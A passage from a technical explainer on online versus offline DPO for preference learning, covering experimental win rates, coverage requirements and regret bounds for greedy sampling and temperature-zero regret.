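In the paper's test of DPO itself, the reference model stayed fixed. An online copy of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for five iterations on its own summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by a larger reward model. An offline copy made five passes over the data from the first iteration. Averaged over five runs, the online copy kept improving and ended well ahead, while the offline copy levelled off or declined after the first pass.

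The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, one iteration | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, two iterations | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, three iterations | 45.4% |

The online version received new labels in every iteration, while the offline one reused the same set. The theorem holds the number of comparisons equal across methods, so part of the gap may reflect the online version's extra data. The experiment by Swamy and colleagues controls for this better, because its online round used no new human judgements. In both cases a reward model supplied the labels, and a model trained on such labels converges to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

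### The first batch still has to find something

The fast convergence is consistent with the example in which online DPO makes no progress, because the guarantee applies only when each batch is larger than about $C$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* states that this requirement is unavoidable when the first responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In that paper's worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with $R$. In the example of Xie and colleagues, the requirement enters the theorem through $\lambda$, because $\pi^*_\beta$ almost always gives the same response and its features hardly vary.

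The benefit of online DPO depends on the starting model. If the model gives a good answer to one prompt in 50, a modest batch will contain many, and each update makes them more common. If it gives one in a billion, the first batch will almost certainly contain no good answers to reinforce.

The paper also describes a method that removes the first batch's dependence on what the reference policy covers. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen before training so that the comparisons vary in every direction of feature space. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough. Annotators may see responses that neither the reference nor the current model would produce. The method needs features that determine the reward. It also needs a separate calculation over all possible responses to each prompt, which is feasible for a small table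 of responses but not for text.

### Low regret without deliberate exploration

Other theorems appear to go further and make exploration unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that always adopts the optimal policy for its current reward estimate. The learner still samples at random from that policy, and "greedy" means only that it adds no bonus for uncertainty. One response in each pair comes from this policy and the other from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret under $J_\beta$ over $T$ rounds is of order

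$$\exp(1/\beta)\; d_E\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards and $d_E$, the eluder dimension, measures how often new responses can still contradict what the earlier data implied. Growth with $\log T$ is much slower than the $\sqrt T$ that is usual without regularisation.

The factor $\exp(1/\beta)$ reconciles this result with the lower bound. As noted earlier, an optimal policy can give any response at most $\exp(1/\beta)$ times as often as the reference does, so the factor also limits how long the learner may have to wait for a good response to appear. It is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. In simulations at $\beta = 1$, where exploration matters least, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism, with slightly higher total regret.

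Kang obtains an even stronger-looking result for temperature-zero regret, which is measured only on the learned reward's top-ranked response. The expected total of this regret stays below a fixed constant, however many rounds there are. The result extends to online DPO if the policy class consists of the optimal policies for the same candidate rewards and each round reaches the exact minimum.

As in Kang's offline theorem, every candidate reward must have a single best response that leads by a fixed margin. The two-candidate example breaks this condition because the implicit reward of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rates both responses equally. Replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the class with a policy that favours the common response would satisfy the condition, but online DPO could still choose the worse response for about as many rounds as before. The constant in the regret bound is large enough to allow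 this. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of $\exp(8B/\beta)$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after centring. At $B = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

Kang's simulation had six possible responses and values of $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1. The temperature-zero regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. The reference policy gave each response with probability 1/6, so the best one appeared within the first few rounds.
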